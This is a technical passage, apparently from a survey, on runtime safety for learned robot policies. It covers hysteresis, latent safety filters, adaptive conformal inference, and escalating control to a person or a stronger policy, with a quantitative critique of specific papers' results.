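There is a strong case for using learned uncertainty as a trigger for intervention, because many failures break no physical limit until it is too late. An arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong bottle keeps a safe distance and speed throughout, so a distance sensor cannot detect the mistake. A probe on the policy's hidden states may give a warning while there is still time to ask the operator.

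The case against using it for permission rests on what happens when it is wrong. Let v_fixed be a speed limit that the engineer has justified without the learned model, often from a safety standard, and let v_learned be the speed that the confidence estimate suggests. A one-way rule sets

v_max = min(v_fixed, v_learned).

Suppose the arm's fixed speed limit is 0.25 metres per second, and an overconfident model wrongly suggests that 0.5 is safe. Under the one-way rule, confidence can only lower the limit, so the arm still moves at 0.25. If confidence could also raise the limit, the arm would move at 0.5, with four times the kinetic energy. The same concern applies to latent safety filters, which evaluate actions in a world model's learned state.

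Under the rule, a limit set for the worst case slows the robot everywhere. Where that is too slow, the engineer can justify a higher limit with evidence from a source whose errors they have measured and whose failures don't coincide with the policy's, such as a scanner that checks for people within two metres. The policy's own confidence is a poor substitute because the conditions that lead the policy to choose a bad action, such as an unfamiliar bottle that resembles a familiar one, can also make its confidence high.

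Even if learned uncertainty can only add restrictions, those restrictions can be unsafe. For example, a false alarm that freezes an arm holding a hot pan beside a child creates a new hazard. Learned uncertainty should therefore be allowed to select only responses that the trusted controller can carry out safely from the current state.

### When to return control

A restriction that ends as soon as the risk falls can itself cause harm. Suppose the robot slows down above a failure probability of 10% and speeds up below it, and the estimate moves between 9% and 11%. At 20 checks per second, the arm could change speed up to 20 times a second and shake the bottle loose. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using two thresholds, for instance slowing down above 10% and speeding up only below 5%. A minimum holding time helps keep the restriction in place during brief dips in the estimate. *AEGIS*, a system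 in which a probe on SmolVLA's hidden states triggers a change of policy, uses both methods and also caps how much it may intervene.

Separate thresholds for restricting and releasing the robot are not enough to stop it from switching back and forth if the restriction itself lowers the estimated risk. Suppose the estimated failure probability is 12% at full speed and 4% at half speed. The robot slows down, the estimate falls to 4%, the robot speeds up, and the estimate returns to 12%. The release rule should therefore use the estimated risk of the action the robot is about to resume, not the risk of its current action.

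Time limits keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent. A robot that is waiting for an operator needs a next step in case nobody answers, such as lowering the bottle to the table after 20 seconds. When the time runs out, the robot must never go ahead with the action that prompted the call. Time limits can also apply to a lack of progress. The simple alarm that Jiang and colleagues use for comparison goes off when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or has explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

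Before the policy gets control back, new observations should show that the cause of the intervention is gone. The arm should also be in a position from which the safe controller could take over again, with enough margin that the next small movement doesn't trigger another switch. The policy then has to plan from a new image. The remaining actions in its old chunk were planned for a scene that the safe controller has since changed, and executing them could send the gripper to where the bottle used to be.

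Even with these conditions, the two controllers can pass control back and forth forever. The policy pushes the bottle against the edge of the rack, the safe controller pulls it back, and the policy pushes it there again. Each switch is correct, but the task never finishes. Requiring every round to make progress prevents this. If the bottle starts 30 centimetres from its place and each round must bring it at least 5 centimetres closer, the robot will either succeed or call for help within six rounds.

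*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) proves a theorem based on a similar idea. The learned controller's actions can create a debt, and it regains control only once that debt is cleared. Under the theorem's conditions, control switches a finite number of times and the robot reaches its goal. The supervisor ran every 50 milliseconds on a 6,000-kilogram robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, which shows that the debt accounting is fast enough for a heavy machine. An arm holding a bottle would also need a measure of progress that still works after the bottle has slipped or turned in the gripper.

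## Restricting the robot's motion when the model may be wrong

A safe controller can take over in time only if the monitor can predict where an action leads. A formula gives this prediction for a braking cart, but no simple formula predicts when a bottle tips or an open bag spills. *Latent safety filters* learn to predict such failures from camera images. They use a world model to predict the result of each proposed action, and replace the action if the value of the predicted state is too low. If the world model is wrong, the filter may allow a dangerous action.

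### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed these filters and tested one on a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. They built it in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. For the bag, the team used 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets.
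2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier ℓ(z) on the latent states. It is positive for safe states and negative for failures, so ℓ = 0 is the learned failure boundary.
3. Use the world model to compute a value V(z), the lowest ℓ the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. With z′ as the predicted next state after action a, this is V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}. The actions that achieve the maximum form the *safe policy*.
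4. Before each action, predict the state z′ it leads to. If V(z′) is above a threshold δ, execute the action. Otherwise, execute the safe policy's action.

A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one simulated attempt, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share of attempts in which blocks toppled from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

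### How an optimistic world model delays the intervention

Suppose the gripper is about to bump the wine bottle. ℓ is 0.9 if the bottle is upright, 0.4 if it is tilted and −1 if it has fallen. In reality, a tilted bottle always falls here, so

V(tilted) = min{0.4, −1} = −1.

With a threshold of 0.1, the filter blocks the bump. Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that pulling the gripper back will set a tilted bottle upright. Then

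V(tilted) = min{0.4, 0.9} = 0.4,

and the filter allows the bump. It intervenes one step later, when the bottle is already tilting and pulling back no longer helps. The failure classifier was right about all three states, but one wrong prediction about the rescue made the value 1.4 too high.

Taking the maximum over actions favours overestimated outcomes, just as picking the best of ten noisy grasp estimates does. Berger and colleagues found that some world models drift towards familiar, high-reward states, which would also push the value up.

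A change in the physics can have the same effect. The simulated car of Nakamura and colleagues drives at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If a slippery surface raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second and the turning rate stays the same, the radius grows to 1.2 metres. A car heading straight for a wall must then start turning at least 1.2 metres away, but a filter trained on the old speed still assigns a safe value 0.9 metres from the wall.

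Gaps in the training data can also make the value too low. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data with no right turns, the filter rejected states where the robot could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

### UNISafe: counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* how badly a world model can err outside its training data. Their setup had two forbidden regions, and the model's training data included no examples of a car entering one of them. When they had the model predict a drive into that region, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place elsewhere.

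Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that predict the next latent state, and computes a score u from their disagreement. The score leaves out the randomness that each network predicts on its own, so it should reflect missing knowledge and not chance. If u exceeds a threshold ε, the predicted state counts as a failure:

ℓ_new = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. Seo and colleagues then compute the value function from ℓ_new, so the safe policy also learns to stay away from unfamiliar situations.

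In the bottle example, suppose the networks disagree about whether the tilted bottle can be rescued. With u = 0.8, ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, the predicted rescue has an ℓ_new of −0.3, so V(tilted) falls from 0.4 to −0.3 and the filter blocks the bump. If all the networks wrongly predict the same rescue, u stays low, the filter allows the bump, and the bottle falls.

Conformal prediction on familiar trajectories sets ε, so the guarantee covers only false alarms, as with the alarm band. In one car test, raising ε by 0.3 lowered the share of unsafe states the filter recognized from 95% to 43%.

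Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy alone failed in 41% of attempts, the original latent filter reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. More attempts ran out of time with UNISafe (8%) than with the original filter (1%).

### Adaptive conformal inference

UNISafe's threshold stays fixed once the robot is in use. The next two filters adjust during a run, using a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021) present in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for data whose distribution changes over time and tested it on stock prices from a period that included the 2008 financial crisis.

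At each step, the method draws a set around its prediction, such as all points within a radius q_t. The radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors so far, so a smaller α_t gives a larger radius. Once the outcome is known, the method updates α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four hits, which holds the long-run miss rate at 20%. The controller for the conveyor belt's speed uses the same principle.

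The proof is short and needs no exchangeability. If α_t falls below 0, the radius becomes infinite, so the next outcome can't be a miss and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, the next outcome must be a miss, and α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up T updates gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = η(Tα − number of misses),

and since the left side is bounded, the average miss rate after T steps differs from α by at most

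(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η)/(Tη).

A small step size gives a steadier radius but a weaker guarantee for short runs. Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005 on years of daily prices. Over 150 robot steps with a target miss rate of 20%, that value gives a margin of 1.07, so the guarantee allows any miss rate.

A useless method can also easily meet the guarantee. One that set the radius to infinity on four steps out of five and to zero on the fifth would have a miss rate of about 20%, even if it used no information about the robot.

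### ACoFi: moving the threshold

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this method to the value function. Their filter, ACoFi, makes an estimate Q_t of the value of the action before the robot takes it. When the next image arrives, it computes a second estimate from the new latent state:

R_t = (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})}.

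The discount factor γ is close to 1 (0.98 in their tests), so R_t is roughly the lower of the current ℓ and the new value. The error is max{Q_t − R_t, 0}, so it counts only if the action turned out worse than estimated. Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a safety margin q, and the task policy keeps control only if its next action has an estimated value of at least

q + γδ + (1 − γ)ℓ(z).

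If recent estimates were too high, the threshold rises and the safe policy takes over sooner.

But ACoFi computes Q_t and R_t from the same value function, so it can miss an error that affects both. In the bottle example, Q_t for the bump is 0.4. The next image shows a tilted bottle, but the value function still rates it at 0.4, so R_t is also about 0.4 and the error is 0. The value function's estimate drops only when the bottle has fallen.

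Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold in a simulated car task with fixed and movable obstacles. In runs of 1,000 steps, the average number of unsafe steps fell from 140 with the fixed threshold to 20 with ACoFi at a target miss rate of 10%. However, they counted a step as unsafe if the learned value was below a limit, so the measure relies on the same function that ACoFi is meant to correct. A count of collisions would have been stronger evidence.

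Both filters also slowed the task down. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi.

### Cao and Bansal: taking the worst case around each prediction

A more direct sign of trouble is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the camera then showed. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use it as follows:

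1. Encode the new image as z_t and measure how far it is from the prediction: e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference on the errors so far to set a radius q_{t+1}, with an upper limit q_max.
3. Predict the state ẑ_{t+1} that the task policy's next action would lead to.
4. Search all latent states within the radius around ẑ_{t+1} for the lowest value: V̄ = min V(z), where ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ min{q_{t+1}, q_max}.
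5. Execute the action if V̄ is above the threshold. Otherwise, use the safe policy.

When the world model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. Larger prediction errors increase the radius, which widens the search and lowers V̄, so the filter intervenes earlier. The radius starts at q_max because few errors are available at the start of a run.

The upper limit is needed because a search that goes too far will find latent states that don't correspond to any real situation. Cao and Bansal set it by taking a high quantile of the errors in each calibration run, then a high quantile of those values across runs.

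The method can react only to errors that have already occurred. In the bottle example, the model predicts the bump itself correctly, so the error is no larger than usual. The filter would block the bump only if the radius were already large enough to include states with a low value.

| Filter | Sign of model error | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Disagreement among predictors, before acting | Counts the prediction as a failure | Misses errors that all the predictors share |
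| ACoFi | Drop in estimated value, after acting | Raises the threshold | Misses errors built into the value function |
| Cao and Bansal | Difference between predicted and observed states, after acting | Uses the worst value within a radius | Needs an error before it can react |

### A slippery car, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with the other two and with the original latent filter. In their first test, a simulated car drove 1.5 times as fast as in training once it entered a slippery region. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without that region.

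The car entered the region at step 10. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the collision. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps, and that car crashed too. The difference between predicted and observed states rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

This is a single illustrative drive, but it agrees with Khan and Šiljak's finding that disagreement decreased on a slippery floor. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes another case, in simulated driving, where the world model's predictions lost information about obstacles and ensemble disagreement detected the obstacles no better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.52).

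In the second test, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary prediction errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When they created larger errors by changing the world model's time step or delaying its images by up to four steps, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original filter.

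UNISafe had the lowest failure count under these changes, but it often didn't finish the task. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the safe policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's images and contacts are so varied that the predictors disagree much more often than for the car. Their own filter also left more attempts unfinished than before the changes. They argue that this is acceptable because the arm can still continue after stalling but can't undo toppling a vase.

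The third test used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total:

- In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented a substantial number of the failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter prevented many.
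- When the images were ten steps old (0.67 seconds), Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

Observed error has its clearest advantage when images are delayed. Each old image looks normal, so the predictors tend to agree, but their predictions don't match the images that arrive. The evidence is limited because each condition had only 20 failed recordings per filter. The replays also continued with the recorded commands whatever the filter did, so they could not show the stalling that UNISafe had in simulation.

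Searching for the worst case takes time. Cao and Bansal's filter needed an average of 39.6 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. The arm ran at 15 steps per second, or 66.7 milliseconds per step, which leaves 27 milliseconds for any other computation that has to run in sequence.

### What the guarantee allows in ten seconds

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

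α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + η)/(Tη).

The first term is the target miss rate. The second is the share of steps on which errors may exceed the upper limit q_max, and the last is the margin from adaptive conformal inference. In the tomato test, α was 0.2, η was 0.05, and α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25. A 10-second run has 150 steps, so the bound is

0.2 + 0.25 + (0.8 + 0.05)/(150 × 0.05) ≈ 0.56.

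In at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most 84 of the 150 steps, or 5.6 of the 10 seconds. The theorem sets no limit for the remaining runs. Longer runs lower the bound only to 45% of steps. The error may in practice exceed the radius much less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Average coverage is weak protection because danger is usually brief. If the tomato leaves the pan within five steps, all five can be among the 84 misses. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that conformal methods of this kind give up the guarantee at each time step in exchange for long-term coverage.

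Misses are also especially likely when conditions change suddenly, because the radius depends on past errors. Suppose the last 100 errors were all below 1, α_t is 0.2, and the errors then jump to 3. The radius reaches 3 only after four misses. At 15 steps per second, that takes 0.27 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels almost 7 centimetres.

With only 10 past errors, a single miss would be enough. In the slippery test, the car reached the slippery region at step 10, when its filter was probably still quick to react, so a change late in a long run would be a harder test.

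*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a safety filter can meet its average error target and still fail much more often on one type of hazard. In the paper's simulated maze, a planner steers a ball past a block whose position varies. The researchers set a filter on the world model's latent state to accept 2% of hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those where the block caused the hazard.

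A stronger guarantee is possible if the conditions don't change. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) also searches for the worst case around a prediction, but calibrates its set on the largest error in each run. As with the alarm band, the set then covers every step of a new run with the chosen probability. In a test with a real robot arm sliding a fried egg onto a plate, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

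Seo and Bajcsy's results also raise a concern about using ordinary distance between latent states, as Cao and Bansal do. In one car test, a set based on ordinary distance led the filter to reject 79% of the safe states. In another, it led the filter to accept 25% of the unsafe ones. Seo and Bajcsy instead measure how far the predicted distribution has moved and exclude unfamiliar latent states, which kept all these error rates below 7%. Nobody has compared their filter directly with Cao and Bansal's.

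Even perfect coverage would not guarantee safety, because it means only that the real latent state lies within the radius. The value function could still be wrong about that state, and the safe policy, which also learned from the faulty world model, could fail to get the robot out of danger.

### How interventions change the data

Adaptive conformal inference works for any sequence of errors, including one that the filter has altered, but the guarantee for the upper limit q_max requires a new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that filtering can violate this condition if the calibration runs contain no recoveries.

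Suppose the arm moves steadily towards the bin in every calibration run. When the filter intervenes, the safe policy pulls the arm back, perhaps with the tomato rolling in the pan. The world model may predict this movement poorly, so the errors grow and the filter keeps intervening. The filter's interventions have then broken exchangeability, as the planner's choice of fast motions did. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this circularity a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

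*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows, for a different safety monitor, that the loss of coverage depends only on how much the distribution of the relevant data changes. This gives a way to bound the loss here, where the relevant data are the error levels of whole runs. If interventions change the probability of any set of error levels by at most 0.2, the 75% guarantee drops to 55% at worst. Interventions that don't change the errors leave the guarantee at 75%.

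The same condition limits the guarantee under outside disturbances. A jerked dustpan or delayed images can raise the errors above any seen in ordinary calibration runs, so the 56% bound doesn't apply to the two tomato tests in which Cao and Bansal's filter had the greatest advantage over the original filter. The evidence for that advantage is only experimental.

### Safety and stalling

A filter can prevent every failure by never letting the robot move. Seo and Bajcsy got a similar result when they removed their filter's limit on unfamiliar states. In a simulated pouring task with changing friction and mass, one task policy's failure rate fell from 42% to 11%, but the policy never completed the task. With the limit, its failure rate was 24% and its success rate was 63%.

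How tightly to restrict the robot depends on how much worse a failure is than a stall. In the test with a stack of three blocks, a version of UNISafe that didn't separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge failed in 18% of attempts and left 28% unfinished, compared with 20% and 8% for the standard version. Even if the 2-point reduction in failures isn't random variation, it justifies the 20-point increase in stalls only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as a stall.

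Some of this trade-off arises because the latent state omits information. A filter can't distinguish situations that share a latent state, so if it refuses an action in a dangerous situation, it must also refuse it in every safe one with the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the filter on the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

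They then trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone. Its filter made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs. With all filters set to the same 2% limit, they let the planner steer the ball through the maze:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| On the world model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
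| On a latent state also trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| On a separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

(The first two columns count only the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the other two count all 150.)

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It had more wall contacts than with the other two filters, partly because the ball kept moving in more episodes. The result comes from one maze and one world model, but the paired scenes are an easy way to test any latent filter. For the wine bottle, an engineer could photograph the same arm position with the bottle in the way and out of it, and check whether the filter's decision changes.

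A better encoder doesn't help a robot that can't resume its task after an intervention. In the vase test, the safe policy pulled the arm back to a position from which the task policy had never learned to continue. Recording such recoveries would let the task policy learn to continue from them and would make the calibration runs more like those the filter produces.

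## Handing a decision or control to a person or a stronger policy

A robot that can't resume its task after an intervention needs help from outside. Engineers speak of *escalation* when a robot passes a decision or control to a person or a stronger policy. The right kind of help depends on why the robot is stuck:

| Reason to escalate | Example | Help that works | Help that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
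| The instruction is ambiguous | "Put the bottle away", with both a rack and a cupboard in view | An answer to a question | A stronger policy, which would also have to guess |
| The policy is incapable | The gripper keeps slipping off a wet bottle | A person or stronger policy that takes over, and demonstrations for next time | A clearer instruction |
| The scene is unfamiliar | A plastic bag covers part of the rack | A person who inspects the images before the arm moves | More action samples from the same policy |

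Requests for help also differ in how much work they require from a person. A person can answer a question in seconds, but taking over the arm takes longer, and teaching it a new grasp may require many demonstrations.

### Acting, asking or calling for a takeover

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, present uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which separates ambiguous instructions from incapable policies. KnowNo, the earlier system that asks a person when several next steps remain plausible, assumes that the robot can carry out any of them. In UPS, the options are outcomes that the robot's own policy is likely to produce:

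1. The policy proposes ten action sequences. One chunk of commands is too short to show how an attempt will end, so a world model predicts the images after each chunk and the policy plans its next chunk from the last predicted image. The two alternate until the end of a phase, such as grasping.
2. A vision-language model describes each imagined outcome in a sentence. The software merges outcomes that mean the same and adds the option "none of the above".
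3. A vision-language model gives each option a probability of being what the user wants.
4. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold set by conformal prediction.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a block, a board with holes and three instructions:

| Option | "The hole in the back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side hole" | "The front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
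| The robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| It uses the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| It uses the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.30. For the back left corner, one action remains and the robot executes it. For the dominant hand, two actions remain, so the robot asks which side the user means. It then rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks the options again. For the front left hole, only "none of the above" remains, so a person takes over.

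During a takeover, the person steers the arm with a hand-held controller, and the software records how their commands differ from the policy's. A small network learns to add this correction, and another learns when to apply it. The robot leaves the correction out of half its later samples to preserve what it could already do. The corrected policy produces different actions, so the team recalibrates the threshold.

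### Probabilities that allow for what the user may mean

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident in step 3. If all ten samples put the block in the right-hand hole, a model will readily accept that hole as the user's dominant side. UPS therefore has the model list possible intentions θ first, and then rate the options under each one:

P(y) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) P(θ | instruction).

Suppose the model gives a 0.8 probability that the user is right-handed and 0.2 that the user is left-handed. None of the samples would suit a left-handed user, so "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.2 instead of almost 0.

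In UPS, the calibration score for a task is 1 minus the lowest probability that any correct option receives in any phase. With 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the threshold comes from the 69th smallest score, because 81 × 0.85 is 68.85, rounded up to 69. KnowNo's score uses the most probable correct option, so its set needs to contain only one acceptable choice. UPS is designed to include all acceptable choices, because a set with only one of two suitable bins would let the robot guess which one the user meant.

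The team tested the method on 40 further cases for each of three tasks: a real arm placing a cup in one of two bins, a real arm inserting a block, and a simulated arm fitting a nut on a peg. Half of the instructions were ambiguous. Listing intentions gave the best balance between reaching the target and avoiding needless questions. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it often treated even clear instructions as ambiguous and asked nearly every time. Probabilities the model wrote out as numbers also worked better than its token probabilities, which favoured some answer letters over others.

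The table shows success rates on the real arm, each from 20 attempts.

| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Choosing among imagined outcomes, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| UPS after learning from takeovers | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

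For clear instructions, nearly all of the improvement comes from predicting outcomes and choosing among them. Calibration and asking questions add 5 points, a difference of one attempt. They add 15 points on both tasks when the instructions are ambiguous.

The 85% target refers to choosing the right response, which includes calling for a takeover when no sample would work. By that measure, UPS was right in 36 of 40 cup attempts before it learned from takeovers. Afterwards it stopped calling for takeovers, but it executed a wrong action in 6 attempts, up from 3. Chance could explain such a small change, but fewer calls still don't prove that the policy has improved.

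### Errors outside the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the imagined outcomes and their descriptions match what would really happen, so it does not cover errors in the world model. If the set of options is right in 85% of cases and the description of the chosen action is true in 90%, both may be correct in as few as 75% of cases.

These errors may also be biased in one direction. Berger and colleagues found that some world models drift back to familiar, successful states. Such a model could predict a firm grasp where the real gripper would slip, and the robot would then go ahead when it should have called for a takeover. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on the block and nut tasks to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. Labelling each calibration option by what happens when the robot executes it would make the guarantee account for this error, but it would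 require many more robot runs.

The test also provides little evidence about incapable policies. In the appendix, Yuan and colleagues report that among 20 clear test instructions on hardware, no sample achieved the goal in one grasping phase and five placing phases. With so few cases, coverage for this group could be well below 85% without anyone noticing. The instructions in the cup test also came from the same list as the calibration cases, so the test doesn't show how the system handles new wording.

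UPS has no separate response for an unfamiliar scene. If the world model's encoder replaces a strange object with one from its training data, the descriptions will read normally and the robot may act on them. A robot would need to check whether the scene is familiar before step 2, and send the camera images to a person if it isn't.

### How much of a person's time each method takes

Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with two older ways of deciding when a person should step in. In *human-gated* intervention (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. In *ensemble-gated* intervention (EnsembleDAgger), the robot calls for a takeover when several copies of its policy disagree. The intervention rate is the share of an attempt's steps that the person controls, averaged over attempts:

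| Method | Cup | Block | Simulated nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| Human-gated | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Ensemble-gated | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The ensemble probably triggered the most requests for help because copies of a policy can disagree about which side of a cup to grasp even when either side would work.

When measuring effort, the team counts a question as a single step, which favours UPS. Suppose an attempt has 200 steps and lasts 20 seconds, and the person takes 5 seconds to answer a question. Answering then takes as long as 50 steps. If half of all attempts lead to one question, counting by time would raise UPS's average rate by about 0.12, putting it above the human-gated method's rate on both real tasks.

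The human-gated rate leaves out the time spent watching. The person has to watch all of every attempt, so a rate that counted this time would be 1. UPS doesn't need anyone to watch, which is its clearest saving.

### Handing over to a stronger policy

A stronger policy can take over faster than a person. *AEGIS*, a June 2026 paper by Josef Chen of KAIKAKU, tests this in simulation. SmolVLA (450 million parameters) controls the arm while a probe on its hidden states estimates the risk of failure. If the risk crosses a threshold, π0.5 (4.14 billion parameters) takes over at the end of the current ten-step chunk and keeps control for at least three chunks. The system allows no switch in the first fifth of an episode, because intervening too early can spoil attempts that are going well.

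Chen ran 700 episodes on ten LIBERO tasks and repeated each from the same starting state under different rules. Two of the rules test whether the probe's timing matters. A "blind" rule ignores the probe but gives the larger policy as many steps as the probe does, spread over the episode in the same way. A "random" rule triggers hand-overs at random steps, as often as the probe does.

| Rule | Lost episodes recovered | Successes spoiled | Overall success |
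|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | 0 of 646 | 0 of 54 | 7.7% |
| Hand-over when the probe signals | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 15.6% |
| Blind hand-over | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random hand-over | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 11.0% |
| SmolVLA goes back and tries again | 15.5% | – | 20.5% |
| Probe, with GR00T N1.7 as the stronger policy | 15.5% | – | 19.1% |
| π0.5 throughout | 31.9% | – | 36.0% |

The probe's timing roughly doubled the number of recoveries, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.0001 or less for both comparisons). The size of the advantage is less certain because the simulator gives slightly different results on different machines. When Chen substituted other available runs of the same episodes, the typical advantage fell from about 5 percentage points to 2.5, though it stayed positive in all 2,000 checks.

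The other rows weaken the case for this hand-over. Returning to an earlier point and retrying with the same small policy recovered more episodes, although Chen had set out to beat that method using the same amount of computation. A real robot can't always go back, for example after breaking a bottle. Running π0.5 throughout more than doubled the success rate again. With the hand-over, π0.5 controlled 38% of the steps, while SmolVLA ran all the time to supply the probe. Judging by parameter counts, that takes about half the computation of π0.5 alone. The saving is worthwhile only if the robot can't run the larger policy continuously.

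Both policies also did far worse than in a pilot on the same set of tasks, where SmolVLA succeeded in about 33% of attempts and π0.5 in about 95%. It is therefore hard to predict how much the hand-over would help if both policies worked as well as they did in the pilot.

A policy that fails less often could even lose by it. Let f be the share of attempts that the small policy would lose on its own. The hand-over recovered 10.1% of those and spoiled 10 of 54 successes, or 18.5%, so it helps overall only if

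0.101f > 0.185(1 − f), which means f > 0.65.

In the test, f was 0.92. At the same rates, a policy that succeeds in 800 of 1,000 attempts would drop to about 672 successes. The rates would surely change with a better policy, and 54 successes are too few to measure the damage precisely (anything from 10% to 31% is plausible). Chen cites an example of this danger from a study of language models, in which a predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.94 lowered task success by 26 points because its interventions disrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

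### What false alarms do to an operator

The project's web page, KAIKAKU's *A Backup Reflex for Physical AI*, shows when the probe raised alarms in 112 recorded episodes. Within the first 30% of each episode, the probe flagged 62 of the 84 failures and none of the 28 successes, but it later flagged 22 of those successes. The threshold came from the same episodes, so results on new ones could be worse. These false alarms are tolerable if they hand control to a stronger policy, though they use some extra computation and spoil some attempts. If each alarm called a person instead, most successful attempts would interrupt somebody.

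Even a much better detector produces mostly false calls if failures are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 attempts would fail, and the detector catches 80% of the failures but also flags 10% of the successes:

- Of the 50 failures, 40 lead to a call and 10 go unnoticed.
- Of the 950 successes, 95 lead to a false call.

Only 40 of the 135 calls, or 30%, are justified. If the policy improves until only 1% of attempts fail, the same detector makes 8 justified calls and 99 false ones. An operator who learns that most calls are false may stop taking them seriously, and this risk grows as the robot improves.

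False calls also delay the operator's response to real ones. Suppose each robot makes 30 attempts an hour, so it calls about four times an hour, and a call takes one minute on average. If calls arrive at random and their lengths are exponentially distributed, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of the operator's time spent on calls.

| Robots per operator | Share of time on calls | Average wait |
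|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 14 | 95% | 17 minutes |

With 15 robots, calls would come in faster than the operator could answer them. With 14 robots, halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would cut the wait from 17 minutes to about 1.6 minutes, even though the detector would catch no more failures.

### Warnings that come too late

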